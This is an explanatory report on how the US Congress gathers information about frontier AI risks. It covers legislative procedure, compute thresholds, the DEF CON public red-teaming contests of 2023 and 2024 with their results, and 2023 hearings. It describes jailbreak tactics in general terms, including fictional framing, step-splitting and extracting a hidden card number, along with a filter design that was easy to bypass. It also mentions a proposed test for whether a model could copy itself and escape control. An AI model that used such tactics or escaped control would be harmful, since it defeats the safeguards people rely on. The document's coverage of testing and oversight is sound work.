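# How the US Congress deals with frontier AI risks and public red-teaming

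## How Congress learns about AI, and what it means to test a model

Since 2023, members of Congress have increasingly had to judge the risks of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Lawmakers mostly cannot inspect these models, which private companies build, so they depend on what developers, federal agencies, outside researchers and their own staff tell them. Some of that information comes from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail or behave harmfully. Public red-teaming is open to people the developer neither employs nor selects.

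### How a bill becomes law

Only a member can introduce a bill, and it lapses if it has not become law by the end of that two-year Congress. The present Congress, the 119th, ends on January 3, 2027. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) describes the usual order of stages, which starts with referral to a committee, though bills often skip stages. In the House, the Speaker sends a bill to every committee with authority over some part of it and names one as primary. The Senate normally sends a bill only to the committee whose subject predominates in the text. AI touches commerce, science, law enforcement and national security, so several committees can claim authority over it, and members dispute which should lead.

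Committees receive far more bills than they can consider. The chair, always a member of the majority party, decides which get attention. A chair may hold a hearing, where invited witnesses comment on a bill or a problem, though a bill can advance without one. To send a bill to the full chamber, the committee normally holds a markup, a meeting where members vote on amendments and then on whether to report the bill. Committees rarely hold a markup unless they expect the bill to win that vote. A markup is therefore much better evidence of support than an introduction, which takes only one member, or a hearing, which a chair may hold just to draw attention to an issue.

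Many bills that committees approve never reach a floor vote. In the House, majority party leaders largely decide which bills get one. Most of those bills go through a fast procedure that allows 40 minutes of debate and no floor amendments but requires a two-thirds majority. In the Senate, opponents can prolong debate on most bills until three-fifths of senators, usually 60, vote to end it. Senate amendments generally need not concern the same subject as the bill, so a senator can try to attach an AI measure to unrelated legislation. Both chambers must pass identical text, which the President signs or vetoes. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

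### Caucuses, committees and the minority party

A caucus is an informal group of members with a shared interest. In *Congressional Member Organizations (CMOs) and Informal Member Groups*, Eckman (2023) counted 820 such groups in the Congress of 2021–2022, up from five in 1971–1972. The Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus, for example, brings together experts from universities, government and companies to inform lawmakers. A caucus can hold briefings and build support for a bill, but it cannot report the bill to the full chamber or compel anyone to testify. House members may have their own staff work for an ordinary caucus, but it gets no office space, and House rules bar it from accepting money, goods or services from private donors. Eckman lists several criticisms of caucuses, including that they can win undue attention for special interests.

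A committee has only the legal powers that its chamber has delegated to it. Its investigations must fall within its subject area and serve a valid legislative purpose, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight and Investigations* (2024). A standing committee, which is permanent, can hold hearings, amend and report bills, and issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify or hand over documents. Its subcommittees can also hold hearings and issue subpoenas, and some amend bills, but only the full committee can report them. A select committee, which a chamber creates for a particular subject and often for a limited time, has the powers that its founding resolution grants.

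The House and Senate differ on who can issue subpoenas. Most House committees let the chair issue one alone, usually after notifying or consulting the ranking member, the senior member of the minority party. In the Senate, the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) identifies only two panels whose chairs can act without the ranking member's consent, the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee and its Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. An AI company that declines to answer a single senator therefore faces little immediate legal risk, unless that senator chairs one of those two panels.

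Minority members cannot open an official investigation or issue subpoenas. In the House, they can question each witness for up to five minutes and demand at least one day of hearings with witnesses of their choosing. They seldom use this second right, which the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2025) describes as a "backstop", because the majority usually agrees to invite a minority witness anyway. When they do use it, the chair still sets the date and decides whether their witnesses take an oath. Senators in the minority have more leverage because they can delay legislation that the majority wants.

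Another law lets seven members of the House oversight committee, or five of its Senate counterpart, request information from a federal agency. Since 2023, House rules have required the committee's chair to be one of the seven. The law doesn't cover private companies, so members could use it to request a government office's test records but not a developer's own. Courts have not settled whether members can enforce such a request.

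### The channels of information

The main channels differ in who picks the source and in whether the public sees the answer.

| Channel | Who chooses the source | Does the public see the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Open hearing | The chair, usually after negotiation with the minority | Yes |
| Closed hearing | The chair, usually after negotiation with the minority | Normally only if the committee votes to release it |
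| Classified briefing | The agency that holds the information, often at a committee's request | No |
| Letter | The member or members who write it | Only if the sender or recipient publishes it |
| Subpoena | The chair or the committee, under its rules | The committee decides |
| Roundtable or caucus briefing | The members who convene it | The conveners decide |
| Congressional Research Service | Its analysts, in answer to a member's request | General reports, yes; confidential replies, only if the member releases them |
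| Government Accountability Office | Its auditors, usually at the request of Congress | Yes, unless the report is classified |

Witnesses at a hearing submit written statements, speak briefly and then take questions. Some committees require an oath, and many leave it to the chair. Knowingly making a material false statement in a committee's investigation is a crime even without an oath. Committees can also take depositions, which are sworn interviews in private. Committee lawyers can conduct these without a member present, which allows longer and more technical questioning than the five-minute turns at a hearing. At a roundtable, members and guests discuss a subject without formal testimony.

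Closed sessions let officials discuss material they would not disclose in public, but fewer people can check it. Members of Congress do not need security clearances, though the executive branch claims the final say over whether a member needs to know a particular secret. Congressional aides do need clearances, so a lawmaker may have to assess a classified finding about an AI model without the aide who understands the subject best.

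Most congressional inquiries rely on voluntary cooperation. Any member can write to a company, which may answer fully, partly or not at all. The Supreme Court observed in 1927 that "information which is volunteered is not always accurate or complete", and upheld the power to compel testimony for that reason. But compulsion can be slow. If someone defies a subpoena, the chamber can ask a court to order compliance or refer the case to the Justice Department for prosecution, though prosecution may punish the person without producing the documents.

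Commercial secrecy gives companies limited protection against Congress, because federal courts have held that laws against public disclosure do not by themselves justify withholding information from it. If a company or an outside tester is willing to cooperate but worries about a duty of confidentiality, a committee can provide legal cover by issuing what the Congressional Research Service calls a "friendly subpoena".

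Congress also has its own research staff. The Congressional Research Service answers requests from any member of either party, confidentially and without recommending policy. It cannot conduct audits or field investigations. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies and programs and publishes its unclassified reports. In 2019 it set up a science and technology office, with plans to expand from 49 analysts to 140. Neither agency ordinarily tests companies' AI models before release.

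From 1972 to 1995 Congress had its own adviser on technology, the Office of Technology Assessment. One argument for creating it was that lawmakers lacked independent advice. In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett complained that committees often relied on the scientists who had conceived a program and would spend the money if Congress approved it. The same objection applies to AI hearings where developers are the main witnesses.

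The Office of Technology Assessment produced about 750 assessments and other papers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. Committees requested the projects, and the office released finished reports to Congress and the public at the same time, according to The Scientist's *Can the Office of Technology Assessment Be Privatized?* Admirers found its work balanced and authoritative, while critics considered it too slow for legislation, sometimes biased, and a duplicate of work done elsewhere. Congress cut its funding during a wider effort to shrink government, and the office closed on September 29, 1995, according to Princeton University's archive of its publications.

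Congress never repealed the law that established the office, so it could revive the office largely by funding it. In October 2026 five House members, four Democrats and one Republican, instead proposed a successor, the Congressional Office of Technology. One of them, Sean Casten, said in U.S. Representative Don Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition to Create* (2026) that he felt able to evaluate energy technologies but could not claim the same expertise in cybersecurity. The bill would require answers within two weeks, which addresses the old complaint that the office was too slow. However, Will (2026) pointed out in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* that the bill specifies no funding and that similar bills in earlier Congresses did not advance.

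### Frontier models and the 10^26 threshold

A law that applies to frontier models has to define them, and several bills do so by training compute. Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, with the help of a very large body of data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that this process takes. For many language models a common approximation is

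C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes in training. A model with one trillion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens would take about 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or roughly 10^26 operations. One chip sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations per second would need almost 8,000 years to perform them. A cluster of 100,000 such chips would need about a month.

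President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but several bills still use the figure. A compute threshold is practical because developers can estimate compute before training starts, when there is no finished model to test. But compute doesn't measure how dangerous a model is. Better training methods can produce the same abilities with fewer operations, and a smaller model trained on specialized data may pose a serious risk in one field. A threshold can therefore identify developers that deserve scrutiny, but their models still need to be tested.

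### Red-teaming, evaluation and audit

Suppose a company promises that its chatbot will refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent, and promises to check this before every release. A benchmark evaluation would put the same 500 dangerous questions to each version and count the refusals. If the chatbot refuses 490, it scores 98 percent, and anyone with the same questions can compare the chatbot with a rival. The score is only weak evidence of how the chatbot would respond to questions outside the set.

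A red team would look for such weaknesses. A chemist might present the request as part of a novel, or split it into steps that each look harmless, until the chatbot reveals something it should have withheld. One success proves that the weakness exists, but doesn't show how often ordinary users would encounter it. If the testers find no weakness, the chatbot may be robust, or they may have lacked time, skill or access. "Evaluation" means any structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, so it includes both benchmarks and red-teaming.

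An auditor would check whether the company kept its promise. The auditor could do this without using the chatbot, by reading records to see whether staff ran the test before each release and acted on the results. In GAO's compliance audits of government programs, auditors similarly compare conduct with laws, contracts or other set requirements. A company with weak rules can pass an audit and still release a dangerous model.

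People use "red-teaming" to mean different things. CSET (2024), a research center at Georgetown University, found at that year's DEF CON hacker conference that people mostly used "AI red-teaming" to mean attacking a language model through prompts. Cybersecurity specialists use the word for attacks on computer systems, which for AI would include the model and the software around it. The two kinds of testing need different skills and neither can replace the other, so a bill that requires "red-teaming" without defining it could leave out some of the testing its sponsors want.

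An exercise at the same conference showed how much work rigorous red-teaming takes. Participants tried to make one model depart from its model card, the document that describes its intended behavior. Because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, they had to show that their inputs were statistically likely to produce a bad output. Software automated some of the repetition, but human judges still spent the whole weekend assessing the reports.

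### Four questions about any test

"Testing" can mean volunteers typing prompts over a weekend or a government inspection that decides whether a product reaches the market. These schemes differ in who does the testing, what access the testers have, who sees the results, and what happens after a bad result.

A model's tester may be its developer, a federal agency, a private firm or the public, and each has different skills and incentives. The tester may have access only to the chat window that every customer uses, or also to a version without safeguards, the developer's internal records or the model's parameters. Results may go to the developer alone, to an agency, to Congress in confidence or to everyone. A bad result may lead only to a published report, or the developer may have to repair the model, delay its release or pay a penalty.

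## The 2023 public red-teaming event that the Congressional AI Caucus backed

In August 2023, 2,244 people tried to make commercial chatbots misbehave at DEF CON, an annual hacker conference in Las Vegas. The White House had announced the event in May, and the Congressional AI Caucus had endorsed it. According to CyberScoop's *Coming to DEF CON 31*, a senior administration official called it the first public assessment of large language models, the systems behind text chatbots.

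### The caucus and SeedAI

The caucus is a bipartisan group of House members. It aims to inform lawmakers and to ensure that Americans benefit as fully as possible from rapid innovation, so it promotes AI as well as discussing its risks.

The Congressional AI Caucus's best-documented earlier project, AI Across America, was a planned series of forums on bringing AI education, training and research to communities nationwide. When the caucus announced the project, its co-chairs were Jerry McNerney, a California Democrat, and Anthony Gonzalez, an Ohio Republican. They added Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, and Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican, as vice chairs. Eshoo was a co-chair by the summer of the DEF CON event and used that title in *Eshoo Applauds Biden Administration and Technology Companies' Commitment to AI Safety* (2023). Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, was a vice chair by February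 2024, according to the Falls Church News-Press (2024). The caucus now lists four chairs, who are Beyer, McCaul, the California Republican Jay Obernolte and the California Democrat Doris Matsui.

For AI Across America, the caucus partnered with SeedAI, a nonprofit that Austin Carson founded in 2021 to widen access to AI. Carson had been McCaul's legislative director and later set up the Washington office of the chipmaker Nvidia, according to DEF CON's *Hack the Future*. These jobs gave him contacts in Congress and the industry. Nvidia, his former employer, also had a model tested at the event he helped organize.

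The caucus's support for the event was modest. AI Village (2023), the community of hackers and data scientists that hosted it, announced that the caucus was collaborating "as part of their AI Primer series" and that the organizers would adapt the exercise into educational programming for the caucus and other officials. Leaders of the House caucus and its Senate counterpart also made announcements after the White House's on May 4. After the event, the organizers' press release, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* (Business Wire), again named the caucus as a supporter that would receive educational programming. None of these accounts mentions money or staff from the caucus, or a caucus member at DEF CON.

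The White House did more. Its Office of Science and Technology Policy helped design the challenge, and the office's director, Arati Prabhakar, spent an hour trying the tasks and talking with students. DEF CON also held a session on why Congress and the White House were supporting AI red-teaming. It listed Carson and Prabhakar as speakers, but no member of Congress.

### How the organizers won over the companies

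Sven Cattell, the founder of AI Village, first planned a contest for image generators in 2022. In AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap*, he recalls that a few developers were interested before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and none afterward. People were posting harmful ChatGPT answers online, and the companies' lawyers and communications staff assumed that AI Village wanted to do the same. By the end of January 2023, the organizers had decided to cancel the contest.

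Cattell then met Carson at Hackers on the Hill, an event that brings security researchers to Congress, and Carson told him he would get it done. In March, the organizers held a trial at South by Southwest, a festival in Texas, with 30 students from Houston Community College and an openly available model. Cattell met McCaul, other legislators and White House staff there. A software bug prevented the organizers from testing the grading, but the students enjoyed themselves and developers started to show interest.

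The White House's involvement settled whether the companies would take part. Its science office liked the event because it fitted the principles the office had published in the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. According to Cattell, the top leadership of each company had to agree because the White House would be announcing the companies' participation.

The developers could set conditions because nobody could compel them to take part. The organizers agreed to hide which company had made each model and to wait six months before disclosing the findings. "We have agreements that are more constraining than I'd like," Cattell told CyberScoop for *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT*.

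### How the challenge worked

Eight developers supplied models: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI. Microsoft also took part. Scale AI, which already worked for most of them, built the testing platform.

Humane Intelligence organized the event with AI Village and SeedAI, and led the design of the tasks. Its co-founder Rumman Chowdhury testified to Congress about AI in 2023. Humane Intelligence is a nonprofit, but at the time it also offered to help AI companies review their products before release.

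The organizers wanted testers from outside the usual hacker crowd, so they brought 220 students and members of community groups from 18 states. These included more than 60 Black and Brown residents of Tulsa's Greenwood district, who came with Black Tech Street, a local group. About 2,500 people lined up on the first morning.

Each participant had 50 minutes at one of 156 laptops. The format came from "capture the flag" hacking contests, in which players earn points by solving set problems. Participants chose among 21 tasks and chatted with a model without knowing who had made it. When they thought they had succeeded, they submitted the conversation, and judges decided whether it earned points. The three highest scorers each won a graphics processor worth about $4,500.

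Some tasks had a clear measure of success, such as getting a model to make an arithmetic mistake or reveal a credit card number it was supposed to keep hidden. Others involved false statements about law, politics or geography. In the most subjective tasks, participants tried to elicit stereotypes, excuses for human rights abuses or claims that one group of people was worth less than another.

The organizers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, link each task to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The tasks cover four of its five principles: safety, discrimination, privacy, and notice that a person is dealing with AI. None covers the fifth, access to a human alternative. No task specifically concerns biological or chemical weapons either, so lawmakers can learn very little from the results about the catastrophic risks that later bills address.

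### The results

Over two and a half days, participants and models exchanged 164,208 messages in 17,469 conversations, nearly eight conversations per person. Participants submitted 6,384 of these conversations and judges accepted 2,702, or 42 percent. (The organizers' slides print 45.39 percent, which does not match their own counts.)

The organizers published their full report in April 2024. The table combines the acceptance rates from that report, as given by ITPro Today, with the conversation counts from the slides.

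| What participants tried to make the model do | Conversations | Share of submissions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Make an arithmetic mistake | 1,668 | 76% |
| Describe an invented place as real | 1,069 | 61% |
| Reveal a hidden card number, or grant administrator rights on a fictitious network | 3,728 | More than half |
| Misstate US law | 435 | 45% |
| Treat groups inconsistently through overcorrection for a minority | 191 | 40% |
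| Say that some groups of people are worth less than others | 773 | 24% |
| Excuse human rights violations | 529 | 20% |

Participants found it easy to get the models to make false statements and harder to get them to endorse cruelty. Known hacking tricks seldom worked, and one familiar trick failed in all 580 attempts. The models had more trouble when users were wrong, because the models tended to accept a mistaken assumption and elaborate on it. Chowdhury concluded that companies and regulators should perhaps worry less about elaborate attacks and more about chatbots that reinforce users' misconceptions.

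Similarly, according to the report's executive summary in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), people tell chatbots about their preferences and circumstances much as they would tell another person, which can lead a model to give the answer they want instead of a correct one. When users wrote aggressively, the models mostly matched their tone without becoming more extreme, and in a few cases calmed the exchange.

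### What the numbers can support

The table's percentages show how often judges agreed with participants, who submitted only conversations they already believed were successes. The 76 percent for arithmetic therefore doesn't mean that chatbots got arithmetic wrong 76 percent of the time. A high figure may mean that models often failed at the task, or only that testers could easily recognize a failure, as they can with a wrong sum.

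The share is much lower when measured against all 17,469 conversations, of which judges accepted about 15 percent. This isn't a failure rate either, because one conversation could contain many attempts and people could give up partway through. The testers had also chosen to attend, wanted points and were trying to cause failures. To estimate how often ordinary users would get a wrong or harmful answer, researchers would need a representative sample of ordinary questions, with every answer graded.

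One participant got a model to value doctors above people in other professions, and the judges disagreed about whether this met the task of ranking groups of people by worth. Some thought the model was only describing the profession's value to society, while Chowdhury counted the response as a failure. At a rehearsal at Howard University in July, Cattell could not grade several submissions because he lacked the cultural background, and he concluded that final grades needed more than one judge.

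The event could not show which company's model was safest. Some developers supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied a model with extra filters around it. The data that the organizers analyzed did not identify the developers. This protected the companies from an unfair comparison but kept lawmakers and customers from learning whose safeguards were weakest.

Two of the report's five authors worked at Cohere and Google, which had both supplied models. The authors said they did the analysis independently, and they sent the report to corporate, government and nonprofit partners for review before publication. The event was more open than a developer's private testing, but the developers still had a part in judging the results.

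The report's timing limited its use in policy. The organizers had planned to publish it in February 2024 and were about two months late. By then, President Biden's October 2023 executive order required developers of the most advanced systems to conduct red-teaming and report the results to the government. Even earlier, in August 2023, the White House had judged the DEF CON event a success. Alan Mislove, an official in its science office, wrote that month that the event had shown external red-teaming to be an effective way to identify new risks, but noted that the results were "still being analyzed". The event had shown by then that thousands of people could test several companies' models at once, but it was still unclear whether they had found anything the companies did not know.

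Mislove also wrote that the organizers would give the companies the data to help them improve their models, but the published terms did not require companies to fix anything. The caucus had no announced right to see the results early. Axios' *Hackers bring AI security tests to Capitol Hill* (2024) reports that some lawmakers and staff got direct experience of testing in January 2024, at a private session in a House office building that Cattell helped organize.

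### Security theater and the case for wide participation

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) studied six red-teaming exercises, including the one at DEF CON. They used the term "security theater", which means precautions that make people feel safer without making them much safer. They found no agreed definition of red-teaming and no standard for what testers should disclose. The public could see specific examples of harmful behavior in only three of the six cases.

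They also criticized the use of crowds, because testers with little time tend to concentrate on risks where success comes easily and may leave the harder ones unexamined. The organizers' figures for DEF CON fit this pattern. The hidden card number and arithmetic tasks together drew 23 percent of all conversations. Overcorrection and misinformation about citizens' rights together drew less than 3 percent, although a false answer about voting or taxes could do more harm than a wrong sum. The organizers had hoped a points system would spread testers across many harms, but it only partly did.

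Feffer and colleagues accepted that companies might use red-teaming effectively in private, but they objected to offering it as an answer to every regulatory concern. Biden's executive order mentioned red-teaming eight times but, in their view, did not specify who should take part, what resources they needed, or how to report or manage the risks they found. They proposed that organizers decide beforehand which version of a model to test, which risk to look for and what would count as success, and that they later state who must fix the problems. The DEF CON event met these criteria fairly well in its planning, which defined 21 tasks, but poorly in its follow-up.

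The organizers' aim, unlike a regulator's, was to involve more people in testing the models. Cattell argued that companies had mostly red-teamed in private, with specialists, and that the models' varied problems would persist until more people knew how to assess them. Carson said a small group could not foresee the situations in which people from other backgrounds would use a chatbot. Companies also saw some value in outside testers. Michael Sellitto, a policy official at Anthropic, told CyberScoop that a company cannot red-team at scale with its own staff.

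A few of the failures support their case. The leader of a Tulsa nonprofit noticed that a model's flattering account of an early Oklahoma politician left out his role in passing racist laws. A German-speaking doctoral student found that models were more likely to state falsehoods confidently in German than in English. A specialist without that local or linguistic knowledge could easily have missed either problem. But these examples don't show that a crowd finds more than a trained team would for the same cost, because nobody tested the two against each other.

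*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) traces how government and companies came to listen to outsiders about computer security, and presents public AI testing as partly a continuation of that history. In the 1980s, officials and journalists commonly portrayed hackers as criminals. By 1998 the Senate was inviting members of a hacker group, L0pht, to testify about computer security, and in the early 2010s companies such as Google and Facebook were paying outsiders to report software flaws.

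Researchers from two groups interviewed 26 practitioners and participants and observed three public exercises, including the one at DEF CON. They thought such events gave the public too little power, because people could only look for faults in a finished product and had no say in what a company built. They saw more value in the events as public education. The events also did not scrutinize the companies themselves. Red teams in the military and in cybersecurity may examine an institution's staff, procedures and assumptions along with its technology, but testers who only type prompts cannot. One of the two groups had helped host the DEF CON event, so its criticism is more notable than its praise.

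Another exercise, the AI Democracy Projects, avoided one weakness of the DEF CON design. Its organizers put the same election questions to five leading models and had election officials and other experts rate the answers for accuracy, bias, completeness and harmfulness. Using fewer questions and chosen judges let them compare the models directly, but it gave up much of the variety that a crowd provides. This suggests that lawmakers who want both breadth and comparable scores need more than one kind of test.

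### The 2024 event tested flaw reporting

In AI Village's next contest, at DEF CON in August 2024, participants tried to make a model depart from its model card. The contest focused on what happens after an outsider finds a problem, and its announcement asked people to "red team the process" of submitting reports. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit developer, supplied an open model, OLMo, with a separate filter, WildGuard. A panel from the institute and UL Research Institutes, a safety research organization, judged the reports. The organizers deliberately wrote documentation that overstated the system's abilities so that participants would have claims to disprove.

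The contest drew 495 participants, who filed 200 reports and earned $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund. McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024), several of whom were judges or organizers, describe it from that point of view in *To Err is AI*. They distinguish a single bad answer from a systematic flaw. If a developer states that its model refuses 99 percent of dangerous requests, one harmful answer is consistent with that claim. But if a tester sends 200 representative requests and the model answers 20 of them instead of the expected two or so, the tester has good evidence that the documentation is wrong.

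Participants therefore had to show that a problem mattered, that they had evidence for it and that it contradicted the documentation. The panel sent most reports back at the first stage, usually because they gave one example of a known weakness. Participants found this discouraging, so on the first day the panel began paying $50 for an interesting single failure and $500 for a systematic one. Participants soon found that they could earn $50 each for large numbers of jailbreaks, which are attempts to get past safeguards by hiding a harmful purpose. The panel stopped paying the smaller prize for jailbreaks by the end of the day.

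One security engineer started by submitting single jailbreaks and was frustrated when the panel rejected them. After several conversations with the judges, he learned to demonstrate broader failures, and he earned $2,350, including a bonus for the best body of work. McGregor and colleagues think he would have given up without the early $50 payments.

The panel also found a mistake in its own setup through the reports. When WildGuard flagged a dangerous request, the system asked OLMo again with an added instruction to refuse, instead of blocking the answer. OLMo could still comply, which made the system easier to jailbreak than the panel had expected. Participants couldn't see how the parts fitted together, and customers of a commercial chatbot usually can't either. People may therefore learn little about a product's safety by testing only the model inside it.

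The 2024 organizers fixed some of the weaknesses of the 2023 event. Their software kept every prompt and answer, so participants could not report the system's failures while hiding the many times it behaved well. Spot checks caught several reports whose arguments did not match their data. AI Village also promised to publish all the reports, appeals and model responses immediately after the event, without the six-month wait that commercial developers had required. CSET described the contest as "less flashy and more procedural" than the 2023 event. It was also much smaller, and it tested one nonprofit's open model instead of eight developers' systems.

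McGregor and colleagues compare judging each report to a small scientific peer review, and they doubt that the event would have succeeded without judges who could talk to participants in person. For an online version, they recommend report templates, a public database of flaws and a reputation system to screen out careless submitters. A government that invited such reports from the whole country would have to pay for this review or leave it to the companies under scrutiny. It would also have to decide how to protect the people who file reports, a question that legislation addressed in 2024.

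### Public exercises of 2025 and 2026

AI Village announced a third contest in May 2025. Its *Generative Red Team 3* argued that developers cannot anticipate every attack, partly because people invent new ones after a model's release. The organizers planned an online version with partners. In June 2026, AI Village's event index still listed it as beginning "in about a month" and showed no results.

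Larger exercises have taken place elsewhere, some with a government's help. In March and April 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute and Gray Swan, a company that runs red-teaming contests, invited the public to attack AI agents, which can carry out tasks as well as produce text. As at DEF CON, the organizers kept the models anonymous during the contest. Gray Swan (2025) counted 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, of which 62,000, or about 3.4 percent, succeeded, and paid out $171,800 in prizes. This success rate is more informative than the acceptance rates from DEF CON because the organizers also counted failed attempts, though it still describes determined attackers rather than ordinary users.

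Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, worked with Humane Intelligence on a contest about cultural stereotypes in English and Asian languages. Participants from nine countries attended in person, and more than 300 people from seven countries joined online. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (February 2025) named the four models tested, including versions of Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama, whereas DEF CON's organizers had agreed not to name the models in their event.

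The agency held a second, narrower contest in 2026 on whether applications built on AI models leak private data. More than 80 people from 14 Asian countries took part, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026). They were experts in fields such as AI research, cybersecurity and linguistics, a more specialized group than the students and conference visitors at the Las Vegas event.

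## The hearings, closed forums and House task force of 2023 and 2024

While the DEF CON organizers were recruiting testers in 2023, members of Congress were asking experts what the law should require of AI developers. Over the next year and a half, they asked much the same questions in open committee hearings, closed forums run by four senators, and a bipartisan House task force.

Throughout the proceedings, participants proposed that someone independent of the developer should test a powerful model before its release. In 2023 some witnesses wanted a federal agency that could block a release. By December 2024 lawmakers were recommending little more than support for better tests.

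### The Senate hearing of May 2023

On May 16, 2023, the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law questioned three witnesses under oath. They were Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which had released ChatGPT six months earlier; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who had founded two AI companies and was a well-known critic of current AI methods. Thirteen senators took part, according to a summary by the law firm Akin Gump (2023).

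The chair, Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, opened with a clone of his voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. He then argued that the law should make companies test their systems, disclose known risks and give independent researchers access (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). He first asked whether independent laboratories should publish scorecards on models' accuracy. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, already did something similar for facial recognition software.

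Altman called this a great idea. He wanted developers to publish their own test results and independent bodies to publish theirs. Marcus agreed but pointed out that a model's high score may reflect memorization rather than ability if the test questions were in its training data. Testers therefore need to know what the training data contained, and OpenAI had not disclosed this for GPT-4, its newest model at the time.

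The witnesses disagreed about whether a new agency should license AI tools. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, compared AI to nuclear power, where nobody can build a plant without a license, and proposed an agency that could grant and revoke licenses for AI tools. Altman and Marcus agreed. Montgomery opposed a new agency and conceded only that some tools might need a license. She wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI according to their risk, and said existing agencies could act immediately. Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, replied that those agencies lacked money and many of the necessary powers. The law firm Pillsbury lists four senators who supported a new agency at the hearing: Graham and the Democrats Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker.

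John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness for two or three specific reforms. Marcus first proposed a safety review like the one the Food and Drug Administration conducts for medicines. A developer would have to show that a model's benefits outweighed its harms, and qualified outsiders would examine the case before a wide release. He also wanted an agency with the power to recall products, and more money for safety research.

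Altman proposed an agency to license models above a certain capability, tests that a model must pass before release, and independent audits of whether the model met the standards. One test would check whether a model could copy itself and escape its developer's control. Montgomery asked for disclosure of training data and performance, a legal definition of the riskiest uses, and impact assessments for those uses.

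Altman and Marcus agreed less than their answers to Graham suggested. Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, said she could not picture a licensing scheme for so broad a technology. Altman answered that he had future systems in mind, not the models then available. Marcus was already worried about AutoGPT, a program that let a language model write code and use the internet. He wanted its makers to satisfy an outside agency about cybersecurity before releasing it. Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked where the law should set the threshold for regulation. According to Akin Gump, Altman said computing power would be the easiest measure, but he preferred a threshold based on abilities such as manipulating people's beliefs or creating new biological agents.

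Marcus also warned of regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its regulator. He feared rules that would keep small competitors out while only appearing to protect the public. That risk was a reason to be cautious about a leading developer's support for licensing, although Altman said the burden should fall on a small number of companies.

The senators also depended on Altman for much of their information. He testified that OpenAI had spent more than six months evaluating GPT-4, partly with outside red-teamers, but the senators could check this only against what the company had chosen to publish. Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer the new rules. Altman said he loved his current job and offered to recommend other people.

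### The House science hearing of June 2023

Five weeks later, on June 22, a House committee held a two-hour hearing on how to support AI innovation. The official record, the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), lists five witnesses:

- Jason Matheny, president of RAND, a research organization
- Shahin Farshchi, a partner at the investment firm Lux Capital
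- Clement Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models
- Rumman Chowdhury, then a fellow at Harvard University
- Dewey Murdick, executive director of CSET

Lux Capital had led Hugging Face's latest funding round, so two of the five witnesses had a financial connection. Frank Lucas, the Oklahoma Republican who chaired the committee, mentioned it when he introduced them.

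Matheny made the most detailed case for mandatory testing. He wanted developers to assess risks before training a very large model, then evaluate its safety and red-team it before release. He also wanted companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations.

Matheny suggested a way to impose these tests without a new agency. The government buys cloud computing from companies that also rent computers to AI developers. Its contracts could oblige those companies to require safety tests from every developer that used their machines, even one with no federal contract. He compared this to the Common Rule, the federal standard for research on human subjects, which an institution with federal funding must also apply to its partners.

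Lucas asked Matheny whether the law should regulate particular uses of AI or restrict its development more broadly. Matheny answered that nobody may know the dangerous uses of the largest models in advance, so someone has to test the models themselves. Lucas then asked Delangue how to avoid stifling innovation. Delangue preferred to regulate AI in the particular fields where it could do harm, as governments do with ordinary software. They also disagreed about publishing models openly. Matheny wanted red-teaming before anyone published a very large model, because its developer could not take it back. Delangue argued that published models let universities and nonprofits examine them, and that secrecy would slow the United States more than China.

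Zoe Lofgren of California, the senior Democrat, doubted that Congress knew enough to design a licensing system. A license gives permission in advance, and she feared that lawmakers or agencies would set the wrong conditions. She leaned toward registration, under which developers would identify themselves and outsiders could audit their models. Murdick also favored outside auditing and red-teaming, along with a system for reporting harmful incidents. He cautioned that nobody yet knew how to request the right information for overseeing models and training data.

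Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, objected to the phrase "trustworthy AI" because it attributed a human quality to software. He wanted lawmakers to name measurable properties, such as robustness. Matheny agreed that engineers use "trustworthy" to mean safe, reliable and robust. Without such definitions, a law could require a test but leave unclear what counted as passing.

### Rumman Chowdhury's case for outside testing

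Chowdhury had led ethics work at the consulting firm Accenture and at Twitter. She told the committee that companies spend heavily on making their systems trustworthy, but argued that their staff, however skilled, cannot foresee every failure. She also argued that people outside a company have a different job, which is to inform and protect the public.

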